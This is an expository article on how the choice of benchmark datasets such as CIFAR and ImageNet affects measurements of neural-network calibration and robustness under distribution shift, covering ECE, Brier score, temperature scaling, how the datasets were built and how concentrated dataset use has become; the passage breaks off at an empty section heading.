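# How the choice of benchmark dataset shapes calibration and robustness results under distribution shift

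## What calibration and robustness mean and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. Its users want to know how accurate it stays when the pictures change, and how literally to take its probabilities. Researchers test both on a small number of public datasets, and the results can depend on the dataset. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods for getting trustworthy probabilities from a network on steadily harder test data. Stochastic variational inference, which replaces the network's weights with probability distributions and averages the predictions over many draws, held up best on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several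 separately trained networks, did best on CIFAR-10, which holds small colour images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

A reader who relied only on the MNIST results would have picked the wrong method for photographs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the dataset, though, because changing the dataset usually means changing much else in the experiment. The MNIST networks were smaller. Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or shifted them sideways, but corrupted the photographs with noise, blur and similar damage. They also found stochastic variational inference hard to get working on ImageNet.

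### Confidence and calibration

A classification network ends by computing one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give rounded probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.87.

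Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. A classifier whose average confidence lies above its accuracy is overconfident; if it lies below, the classifier is underconfident. The difference has practical weight. A hospital might let a classifier handle the images on which its confidence is high and send the rest to a physician, which is the case that Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use to motivate their study. An overconfident classifier would let errors slip past the physician.

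The condition applies to groups of images, since any single prediction is either right or wrong. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions with confidence 0.7, seven of them correct, which makes the classifier perfectly calibrated for that dataset. The probability in the formula is taken over a particular distribution of images and labels, so calibration is a property of a model and a dataset together, and the same network can become miscalibrated on new data even if its weights haven't changed.

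The condition also covers only the top class. Lane distinguishes this top-label calibration from class-wise calibration, which requires the probabilities for each class to be right separately, and from full calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to be right together. A classifier can have top-label calibration without having either of the others. That would be a serious fault where the second most likely diagnosis is the dangerous one, but most published work checks only the top label.

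A reliability diagram groups test predictions into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. As Guo and colleagues warn, the plot does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

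The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose 100 test images fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 images, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85 (51 correct). The second has 40, with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55 (22 correct). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, which many papers would report as 8%. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If 26 images in the second bin had been correct instead of 22, the model would have been underconfident there by 0.05 rather than overconfident by 0.05, and the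 ECE would still be 0.08.

ECE remains the most popular calibration measure, according to Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, even though its value changes with the number of bins and the size of the test set. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) examined this weakness.

### What ECE misses

A useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. If ten classes are equally common and a model assigns each a probability of 0.1 for every image, its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right a tenth of the time, so it is calibrated. The same is true of any model that returns the class frequencies regardless of the image.

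Two other scores catch it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{i,y_i}$$

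The Brier score and negative log-likelihood are both zero for a classifier that always assigns probability 1 to the correct class. A model that always assigns 0.1 to each of ten classes has a Brier score of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 and a negative log-likelihood of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model does best on average by reporting the true probabilities.

NLL and the Brier score penalize errors differently. With the earlier probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, an image whose true class is the second has an NLL of 2.14 and a Brier score of 1.53. If the true class is the third, the NLL nearly doubles to 4.14, while the Brier score rises only to 1.73. NLL has no upper bound, so a few images with a tiny probability on the true class can dominate the average, which Ovadia and colleagues list as its drawback. Brier scores from different sources may not be directly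 comparable, because Ovadia and colleagues divide the score by the number of classes, while the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) does not. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same predictions would score 100 times lower with the division than without it.

The Brier score also equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty comes from the mix of labels in the test set and is the same for every model. Resolution measures how far the predictions usefully depart from the overall class frequencies, and reliability is the calibration error. For the model that always predicts 0.1, resolution and reliability are both zero, so its entire score of 0.90 is uncertainty.

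In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) showed on ImageNet how much this matters. They measured the accuracy of a widely used vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on 10,000 images, then used that number as the confidence of every prediction on 40,000 others. The predictions did not change, so the accuracy is 85.14% in every row below.

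| Treatment of the network's probabilities | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| One constant confidence for all images | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant's ECE is less than a tenth of that of temperature scaling, a standard correction. But the constant also removes the classifier's ability to distinguish easy images from hard ones, and only the two right-hand columns show this. Readers of a paper that reports only accuracy and ECE could not tell this trick from a real improvement, and Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers report little else.

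Brier score and NLL mix calibration with accuracy, so a more accurate model will usually score better on both even if its confidence is no better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a line that predicts each score from classification error across many models, then comparing the residuals. Without a correction like this, a difference in Brier score between two datasets may only mean that one of them is harder.

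### Temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration is any correction of a model's probabilities after training. The simplest kind is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a value below 1 sharpens them. For the logits 4, 2 and 0, the top probability is 0.87 at T = 1. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability drops to 0.67. The order of the classes never changes, so the prediction and the accuracy stay the same.

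Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out images. Suppose a hundred such images all produce the logits 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct for 67 of them, the second for 24 and the third for 9. The average NLL is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.83 at T = 2, so the fitting procedure moves towards 2, where confidence and accuracy agree. (Mucsányi and colleagues describe a version that searches for the lowest ECE instead. The two need not pick the same T.)

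Networks need this correction because, once they classify nearly all the training images correctly, training can still lower the NLL by scaling up the logits. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 to 8, 4 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.87 to 0.98 and cuts the loss on a correctly classified image from 0.14 to 0.02, without changing any prediction. Guo and colleagues offered this explanation for their 2017 results, in which a 110-layer residual network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%.

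Later studies have cast doubt on their broader worry that more accurate networks are worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, were both highly accurate and well calibrated before any correction. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight classification tasks and reported that networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.

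Guo and colleagues state explicitly that temperature scaling assumes the images used to fit the temperature T come from the same distribution as the test images.

### Robustness and the kinds of distribution shift

Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds up when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. The simplest measure is accuracy on a shifted test set, or the drop from accuracy on an in-distribution test set, which comes from the same distribution as the training data. Models that are more accurate in-distribution tend to be more accurate on shifted data too, so many papers also report effective robustness, the accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts. If models with 80% accuracy on the original test set typically reach 68% on the shifted one, a model that goes from 80% to 72% has four points of effective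 robustness. A model that goes from 90% to 78% may have none, even though it is more accurate on both sets.

Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data. Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) does. Here, x is the image and y is its label.

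Under covariate shift, the images change but the rule connecting image to label stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. Adding noise or blur also causes covariate shift, as long as the object stays recognisable.

In label shift, the class frequencies change while the images within each class look as they did before. This can badly affect calibration. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is developed where half the patients are ill, and 80% of the scans it scores at 0.8 show disease. If it is moved to a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, it still gives such scans a score of 0.8, but their odds of showing disease fall from 4:1 to 4:9, so only 31% of them do.

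In subpopulation shift, the data consist of several groups whose proportions change. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.9 on every image, and is right on 95% of images of common dog breeds and 45% of images of rare ones. If common breeds make up 90% of the test set, overall accuracy is 0.90 and the ECE is zero. With equal numbers of common and rare breeds, accuracy falls to 0.70 and the ECE rises to 0.20. The classifier is underconfident on common breeds and overconfident on rare ones in both test sets, but in the first the two errors cancel out. Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram that reveals such cancellation by splitting each bin into groups, though few papers include one.

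In concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes, for instance because experts have changed the criteria that separate two diagnoses. Real shifts rarely involve only one kind of shift. In the chest X-ray task that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the scanner, the patient population and the share of patients with disease all differ between the two datasets.

Images that belong to none of the classes need different measurements from shifted images, although many authors call both "out-of-distribution". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift. A blurred image of a cat still has a correct label, so one can count errors and compute an ECE. When Ovadia and colleagues showed house numbers to networks trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, no answer could have been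 correct, so accuracy, ECE and Brier score had no meaning. They checked whether confidence was low instead. In the corresponding test on MNIST networks, most methods gave high confidence to images that were not digits.

### Why confidence need not fall when accuracy does

Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall as much as its accuracy when the images get harder, so that users could tell when to stop relying on it. Nothing in how confidence is computed guarantees this. Accuracy depends on the true labels, whereas the network computes its logits from the pixels alone, and the temperature T stays at the value fitted on the held-out images.

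In the earlier example, the logits 4, 2 and 0 at T = 2 gave a confidence of 0.67, which matched an accuracy of 67%. If the images shift so that the first class is correct only half the time, but the logits stay the same, confidence is still 0.67 and the model is overconfident by 0.17. Raising the temperature to about 4.2 would lower confidence to 0.50, but it would leave the model underconfident by 0.17 on the original images. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off in real models, where better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in-distribution.

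Without outside intervention, confidence falls only if the shift shrinks the gaps between the logits. Blur may well do that. But the training loss is computed only on training images, so it doesn't penalize confident errors on other images. If most cars in the training photographs are on a highway, as in an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, the network may come to rely on the road to identify cars. It would then classify a motorcycle on a highway as a car, with undiminished confidence.

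Lane also relays an explanation based on the networks' structure. Most of them use the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the whole network is a function made up of linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, the logits and the gaps between them generally grow in proportion to the distance, and the softmax pushes the top probability towards 1. This explains high confidence on very strange inputs, but it explains less about confidence on a slightly foggy photograph, which is not far from the training data in this sense.

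Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsened with distribution shift for every method they tried, including temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues later saw the same decline, but it was much slower in vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Shift can leave a model underconfident as well as overconfident, because confidence sometimes falls further than accuracy.

### Where a dataset enters the experiment

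In practice, data enter a measurement of "calibration on ImageNet" at five points, although the phrase names only one dataset. The experiment by Minderer and colleagues includes all five.

1. Pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before adapting a model to the task. They compared versions of one network family pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21K (12.8 million) and JFT-300 (300 million). More data raised accuracy and had no consistent effect on calibration: after temperature scaling, the ECE of one model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 on the three. This does not contradict the advantage that Roschewitz and colleagues found for foundation models, because they compared pretrained networks with networks that had no pretraining at all, and the architectures differed as well.

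2. Training on the task itself, here the ImageNet training set. It fixes the list of classes and supplies the labels that the network learns to reproduce. One model in the study, CLIP, skipped this stage and classified images by matching them to the names of the classes.

3. Fitting the calibrator. Minderer and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the ImageNet validation set, 10,000 images, to choose T. A change to this set alone can alter the result. Roschewitz and colleagues added a small number of texture photographs, unrelated to any of their tasks, to the images for fitting, and this was the most effective way they found to improve a single model's calibration under shift. For ensembles they advise against it.

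4. The in-distribution test, which supplies the baseline for every later drop. Minderer and colleagues used the other 80% of the validation set. Guo and colleagues had split the same 50,000 images in half, so the ImageNet figures in the two papers come from different images, and from different binning too (15 bins in one case, 100 in the other).

5. The shifted test. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs, chosen by a procedure that closely follows the original one. ImageNet-C consists of the old validation images after software has added blur, pixelation and other damage. ImageNet-R holds drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A holds photographs selected because a particular network had trouble with them. The last two cover only 200 of the thousand classes. Since ImageNet-C reuses the validation images, Minderer and colleagues had to remove from it every picture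 derived from one that had helped to set the temperature.

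## How CIFAR and ImageNet were built and why they became the defaults

CIFAR and ImageNet both grew out of WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader and narrower ones (a beagle is a kind of hound, a hound is a kind of dog). The ImageNet team entered WordNet's nouns into image search engines, while the CIFAR team drew on an older collection that other researchers had gathered in the same way. Both teams then paid people to remove the images that didn't fit. The datasets differ in image size and in what exactly the teams asked these people to do. These choices still matter because most shifted test sets in use today reuse the classes of CIFAR or ImageNet, and some also reuse the images.

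### CIFAR and its withdrawn parent

Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman published in 2008. They took WordNet's roughly 75,000 non-abstract nouns, searched for each on seven search engines and spent eight months downloading the results. They had no room to store full-size pictures, so they shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels as it came in. They downloaded about 97 million images and kept 79 million after removing blank images and duplicates among the results for each noun.

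Nobody checked the labels. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) points out that each image's label was the search word that had found it, and that many of the images don't clearly show what the label names, or don't show it at all.

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton wanted a clean subset of the tiny images, and Recht and colleagues describe how the team built it. For each of ten classes, the team used WordNet's links to list narrower nouns. They paid students to go through the tiny images for those nouns and pick out the good ones, following written rules that, for example, excluded pictures with two objects of the class. The researchers then checked the students' choices and compared pixels to find near-duplicates, but they missed some test images that closely resemble training images.

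CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 5,000 per class for training and 1,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has 600 images in each of a hundred classes, with 500 for training and 100 for testing. Its classes fall into twenty broader groups, such as fish, flowers and household furniture.

The makers avoided borderline cases. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, explains that the automobile class includes SUVs, that the truck class includes only big trucks, and that neither includes pickups. A pickup is just the sort of vehicle on which a well-calibrated network should hesitate between the two classes, and the CIFAR-10 test never presents one. (CIFAR-100 does have a pickup class.)

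The search words also affected what each class contains. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search noun and found that 250 nouns account for more than 95% of the dataset. In the airplane class, the most common noun is "stealth bomber" and the third most common is "stealth fighter". A network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 airplanes therefore depends to a fair extent on two distinctive military aircraft, and is a weaker measure of its accuracy on airliners than the class name suggests.

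Some CIFAR-10 images are hard for anyone to classify at 32 × 32 pixels. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, Andrej Karpathy reports that he classified 400 images by hand with about 94% accuracy, and he calls some of the images unfair. His result comes from one person and a small sample, with a margin of error of a little over two percentage points. But the best network that Recht and colleagues tested in 2018 reached 97.1% on the original test set, so by then networks probably matched the labels more often than a careful human would.

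MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, the parent dataset of CIFAR, in 2020 after Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu found racist and misogynistic slurs among its categories (Science Foundation Ireland, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library*, 2020). In a statement printed by The Next Web (2020), the dataset's creators attributed the problem to automated collection based on WordNet's nouns. They said the images were too many and too small for people to inspect reliably, and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

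CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed in use after the withdrawal of Tiny Images, the dataset they were drawn from. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page still offers the dataset, with a note that its source has been retracted. The withdrawal did make it harder to build new test sets for research on distribution shift. Recht and colleagues had built one for CIFAR-10 from pictures left over in Tiny Images, matching the original mix of nouns. No other team can now do the same without using a dataset whose creators have asked everyone to delete it.

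### ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues described the first version of the dataset in *ImageNet* (2009). They queried several search engines for each WordNet category. To get more varied pictures, they added words from the broader category to the queries and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about a tenth of the results matched the intended category, so the dataset depended on later sorting.

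The team hired workers for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Each worker saw a batch of candidate images with a definition of the category and marked the images that contained it. Several workers voted on each image. The number of votes varied because people agree much more quickly on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. For each category, the team first gathered many votes on a sample of images to learn how reliable a given pattern of votes was. It then collected votes on the remaining images until it was confident enough in the result.

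Some of ImageNet's label errors arose because the workers accepted or rejected the label used to search for each image, rather than choosing the best of a thousand labels. A photograph of a desk with a monitor on it could pass the vote for "desk", and would have passed for "monitor" just as easily if that had been the search term.

The full collection grew to about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. In a calibration paper, however, "ImageNet" nearly always means the smaller subset used in an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The organisers chose a thousand categories, none of which contains another. Since 2012, about 120 of them have been dog breeds, which the organisers added to make the task finer-grained.

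The contest also had 100,000 test images, but the organisers kept the labels secret and scored the entries themselves. Researchers outside the contest therefore came to use the 50,000 validation images as their test set. This is why Guo and colleagues and Minderer and colleagues both had to split the validation images, using some to fit a temperature and others to measure the result.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (challenge version) |
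|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | 732 to 1,300 |
| Images normally used for testing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | varies; networks often get a 224 × 224 crop |
| Who decided on the labels | paid students, then the researchers | paid students, then the researchers | crowd workers, by vote |

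### What these steps fix in advance

All the images come from the web, so most were taken on purpose by someone who thought them worth publishing. Search engines ranked them by how well they illustrated a word, and human sorters then dropped the unclear ones. As a result, the object in most ImageNet photographs is large and near the middle. The usual test procedure exaggerates this by cropping each image to its centre. Images from wildlife camera traps or hospital scanners would seldom have passed this selection.

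Each ImageNet image has one label, even if it shows several objects. Suppose a network gives "desk" and "monitor" a probability of 0.5 each on photographs that show both, and the label is "desk" for half of them and "monitor" for the rest. The network is calibrated on these photographs but gets half of them wrong, even though every answer names an object in the picture. The challenge's organisers allowed for this with the top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the network's five best guesses. The expected calibration error is normally calculated from the first guess alone, so it makes no such allowance.

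The classes are equal or nearly equal in size in both the training and test sets. A network that has learned to treat every class as equally likely therefore doesn't score worse for it on these test sets. It would score worse if one class made up nine tenths of the images, as the chest X-ray classifier did in the earlier example of label shift.

CIFAR images are also low resolution, with one forty-ninth as many pixels as a 224 × 224 ImageNet crop, so they show fur, fabric and lettering without any fine detail. The same change in pixels affects a larger share of a CIFAR image. A smear three pixels wide covers about a tenth of the width of a CIFAR image, but little more than a hundredth of the width of an ImageNet crop.

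### How recognisable a dataset is

Torralba, one of the makers of Tiny Images, later tested with Alexei Efros whether choices of this kind leave a visible signature. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), they trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve datasets, including Tiny Images and ImageNet, a picture came from. With 1,000 training images from each dataset, the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

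Some of this was easy because the twelve datasets covered different subjects (one consisted of objects photographed on a turntable). So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They suggested several causes. The makers of a dataset choose which pictures to include, and ImageNet, for example, had a disproportionate number of racing cars. Photographers also tend to shoot objects from the same angle. Nearly all the mugs that an image search returned at the time had their handles on the right.

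A neural network can still tell datasets apart when they are larger and more varied. Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three very large web collections whose makers had aimed at broad coverage. They trained a modern convolutional network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of images it hadn't seen 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for chance. Machine-learning researchers averaged about 45% on the same task, so most of what the network picked up isn't obvious to people.

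Liu and He also ruled out the possibility that the network had simply memorised its training images. They split one collection at random into three pretend datasets and trained the network to tell them apart. It could memorise the training images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. On real datasets, its accuracy stayed far above chance when they shrank the images to CIFAR size, and when they enlarged the pool to six datasets that included ImageNet.

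How much this matters for calibration depends on whether a network trained to recognise objects such as dogs and trucks uses the same cues as one trained to recognise datasets. Neither experiment tests this directly. The experiments do show that these cues are abundant, and that a test set drawn from the same collection as the training set can't reveal whether a network relies on them. Learning whether an in-distribution ImageNet result holds for photographs in general therefore requires a test on other data.

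### How they became the defaults

The contest made ImageNet famous. In 2012 Krizhevsky, who had helped to build CIFAR, entered a convolutional network with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. The network, now called AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years nearly every serious entry was a deep network, and researchers measured progress in computer vision by results on the contest's thousand classes.

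CIFAR's advantage was that it required little storage and computation. The download is about 160 megabytes, while the ImageNet challenge images take up well over a hundred gigabytes. ImageNet has 26 times as many training images, each with 49 times as many pixels, so a single pass over it involves some 1,250 times as much image data. A nine-layer residual network can train on CIFAR-10 in about 30 seconds on one V100 graphics card, so 10,000 runs take roughly 83 hours. Calibration research needs many runs because a deep ensemble requires several networks and a fair comparison requires several random starts for every method.

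Most researchers avoid the expense of training on ImageNet by using trained networks whose weights laboratories have published. Anyone can download the weights, run the validation images through the network and store the logits, which is enough to test a new post-hoc calibration method. But this limits the study to the networks other people have trained and the data they used.

Previously published results also encourage researchers to keep using CIFAR and ImageNet. Anyone who proposes a calibration correction in 2026 has to compare it with temperature scaling, and reviewers know roughly how temperature scaling affects a residual network on CIFAR-100. On an unfamiliar dataset, the researcher must rerun every competing method, and readers will wonder whether the comparison was fair.

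Test sets derived from CIFAR and ImageNet made it even harder for researchers to switch to other datasets. CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and similar sets keep all or some of the parent dataset's classes, so researchers can test networks already trained on the parent without retraining them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes the release of harder variants, such as ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, as a normal stage for a benchmark once progress on the original levels off. This is odd for research on distribution shift, because the data that are meant to be different are built from the same list of classes and often from the same photographs.

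### How concentrated research has become

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how concentrated dataset use was across machine learning. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used, and grouped the papers by task, such as image classification or sentiment analysis. Their concentration analysis covers 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks.

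For each task they computed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With n datasets, where dataset i has been used x_i times, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j}$$

and they multiplied it by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means that researchers use all the datasets equally often, and 1 means that they all use the same one. Suppose a field has four datasets, and that researchers have used one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. The formula gives 0.45, and the correction brings it to 0.60.

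That is also the median Koch and colleagues found for 2020. For comparison, they cite the World Bank's figures for income, which range from about 0.25 in Slovenia to 0.63 in South Africa. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Computer vision did not differ significantly from the rest. The trend was weaker in language processing, where whether concentration rose at all depended on how they set up the model.

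They also found that in most tasks the majority of papers use datasets made for a different task, and that researchers at a few elite institutions introduced the dominant datasets. ImageNet is one of their examples of borrowing. Its makers intended it for recognising and locating objects, but researchers now also use it to evaluate image generation. Measuring calibration under shift is also a borrowed use, because the people who sorted the images for CIFAR and ImageNet were not considering whether predictions given a probability of 0.8 would be correct 80% of the time.

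The catalogue, compiled by volunteers and keyword searches, has thin coverage before 2015, and Koch and colleagues had to drop many doubtful links between papers and datasets. The Gini coefficient also doesn't identify which datasets dominate, so it can't show by itself that calibration research depends on CIFAR and ImageNet. Recht and colleagues cite a more direct count for CIFAR-10, which was the second most used dataset, after MNIST, at NIPS 2017, one of the field's main conferences.

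Concentration on a few datasets would be harmless if every reasonable dataset ranked methods the same way. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method can win because the field's accepted benchmarks happen to suit it, which they call the benchmark lottery. Their clearest demonstration uses SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks whose scores people average into one. They ranked some 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Across those rankings, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different top threes.

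About 49 of the 55 models never came first under any selection of four tasks, so the benchmark separated the strong models from the weak. But it was unreliable for choosing among the strong ones, which is what most people consult such a table to do. Dehghani and colleagues report a similar pattern for a suite of 19 visual tasks that includes CIFAR-100 along with satellite and medical images.

Still, both papers make a good case for shared defaults. Koch and colleagues point out that a common dataset spares poorer laboratories the cost of collecting and labelling their own, and that an agreed measure lets a whole field see whether an idea works without waiting for slower judgements such as peer review. Dehghani and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with much of the field's progress.

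There is fairly good evidence that a decade of competition on CIFAR-10 produced real improvements, rather than networks that are good only at its test set. Recht and colleagues ran 30 classifiers on their new CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell, from about 93% to 85% for typical older networks, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and the newest ones kept or extended their lead.

That result concerns accuracy on new pictures found with the same search words in the same collection. It doesn't show whether the best-calibrated network on CIFAR-10 is also the best-calibrated on data from another source. Comparability is also limited, since Guo and colleagues and Minderer and colleagues used different ImageNet splits and bins. The strongest argument for the defaults may be that when two results on the same dataset disagree, researchers can find out why, which they usually can't do when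 both the method and the dataset have changed.

### The same datasets in 2026

Calibration papers published in 2026 still use CIFAR. In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) propose a way to carry uncertainty through all the layers of a transformer. They train their image models only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their vision transformer has seven layers and about six million parameters, which suits the datasets but is much smaller than the pretrained networks whose reliability they say motivated the work.

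Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that networks are often better calibrated early in training than at the end. Their method, EUA-Cal, therefore keeps the final network's predictions close to its early ones. They train on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images. In their results, the ranking of methods depends partly on the dataset. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50 after ordinary training and after three methods meant to improve its calibration.

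| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.36% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| MbLS | 3.51% | 8.62% | 1.42% |
| CSAM | 1.04% | 1.40% | 6.10% |
| EUA-Cal | 0.54% | 1.28% | 1.38% |

In these in-distribution tests, MbLS, which limits the gaps between logits, seems to help very little on the two CIFAR datasets but has the second-lowest ECE of the methods compared on Tiny-ImageNet. CSAM is second-best on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse than ordinary training on Tiny-ImageNet. EUA-Cal comes first on all three datasets, so the main claim for it doesn't depend on which one is used. But someone choosing between the two older methods, MbLS and CSAM, would reach opposite conclusions from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

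Xie and colleagues test calibration under shift on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the CIFAR counterparts of ImageNet-C. For language models, the same paper creates the shift by moving from one question-answering dataset to three others. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) also uses naturally different data outside image classification. It tests weather predictions on stations and periods that the training data did not cover, and review-score predictions on reviews from other websites. For image classification, it uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which it calls "widely used", and creates the shift with CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C at the highest of five corruption levels. Three papers can't show how common this is, but they do show that researchers who are willing to look for naturally different data for other tasks still use corrupted copies of the standard sets when they classify images.

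TrustMix blends a finished network's output with a cautious fallback prediction, and relies more on the fallback as an image looks less like the training data. Ziomek and colleagues compare it with other methods, including temperature scaling, and their conclusion about temperature scaling would have depended on which dataset they used. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it lowered the average ECE of a wide residual network from 0.288 to 0.225, although the margins of error overlap with three runs. On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, it raised the ECE of a vision transformer from 0.028 to 0.101, well outside the margins of error, even though it had improved the same network's calibration on clean images. Because the network changed along with the dataset, we can't tell from these two results which one caused the difference.

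## How the training data affects overconfidence

In 2017, Guo and colleagues claimed that modern neural networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, are poorly calibrated, and much of the research on calibrating image classifiers starts from this claim. A 2005 study had found that networks gave reliable probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues illustrated the change with two networks on CIFAR-100. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) was more accurate but far too confident.

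### The 2017 results by dataset

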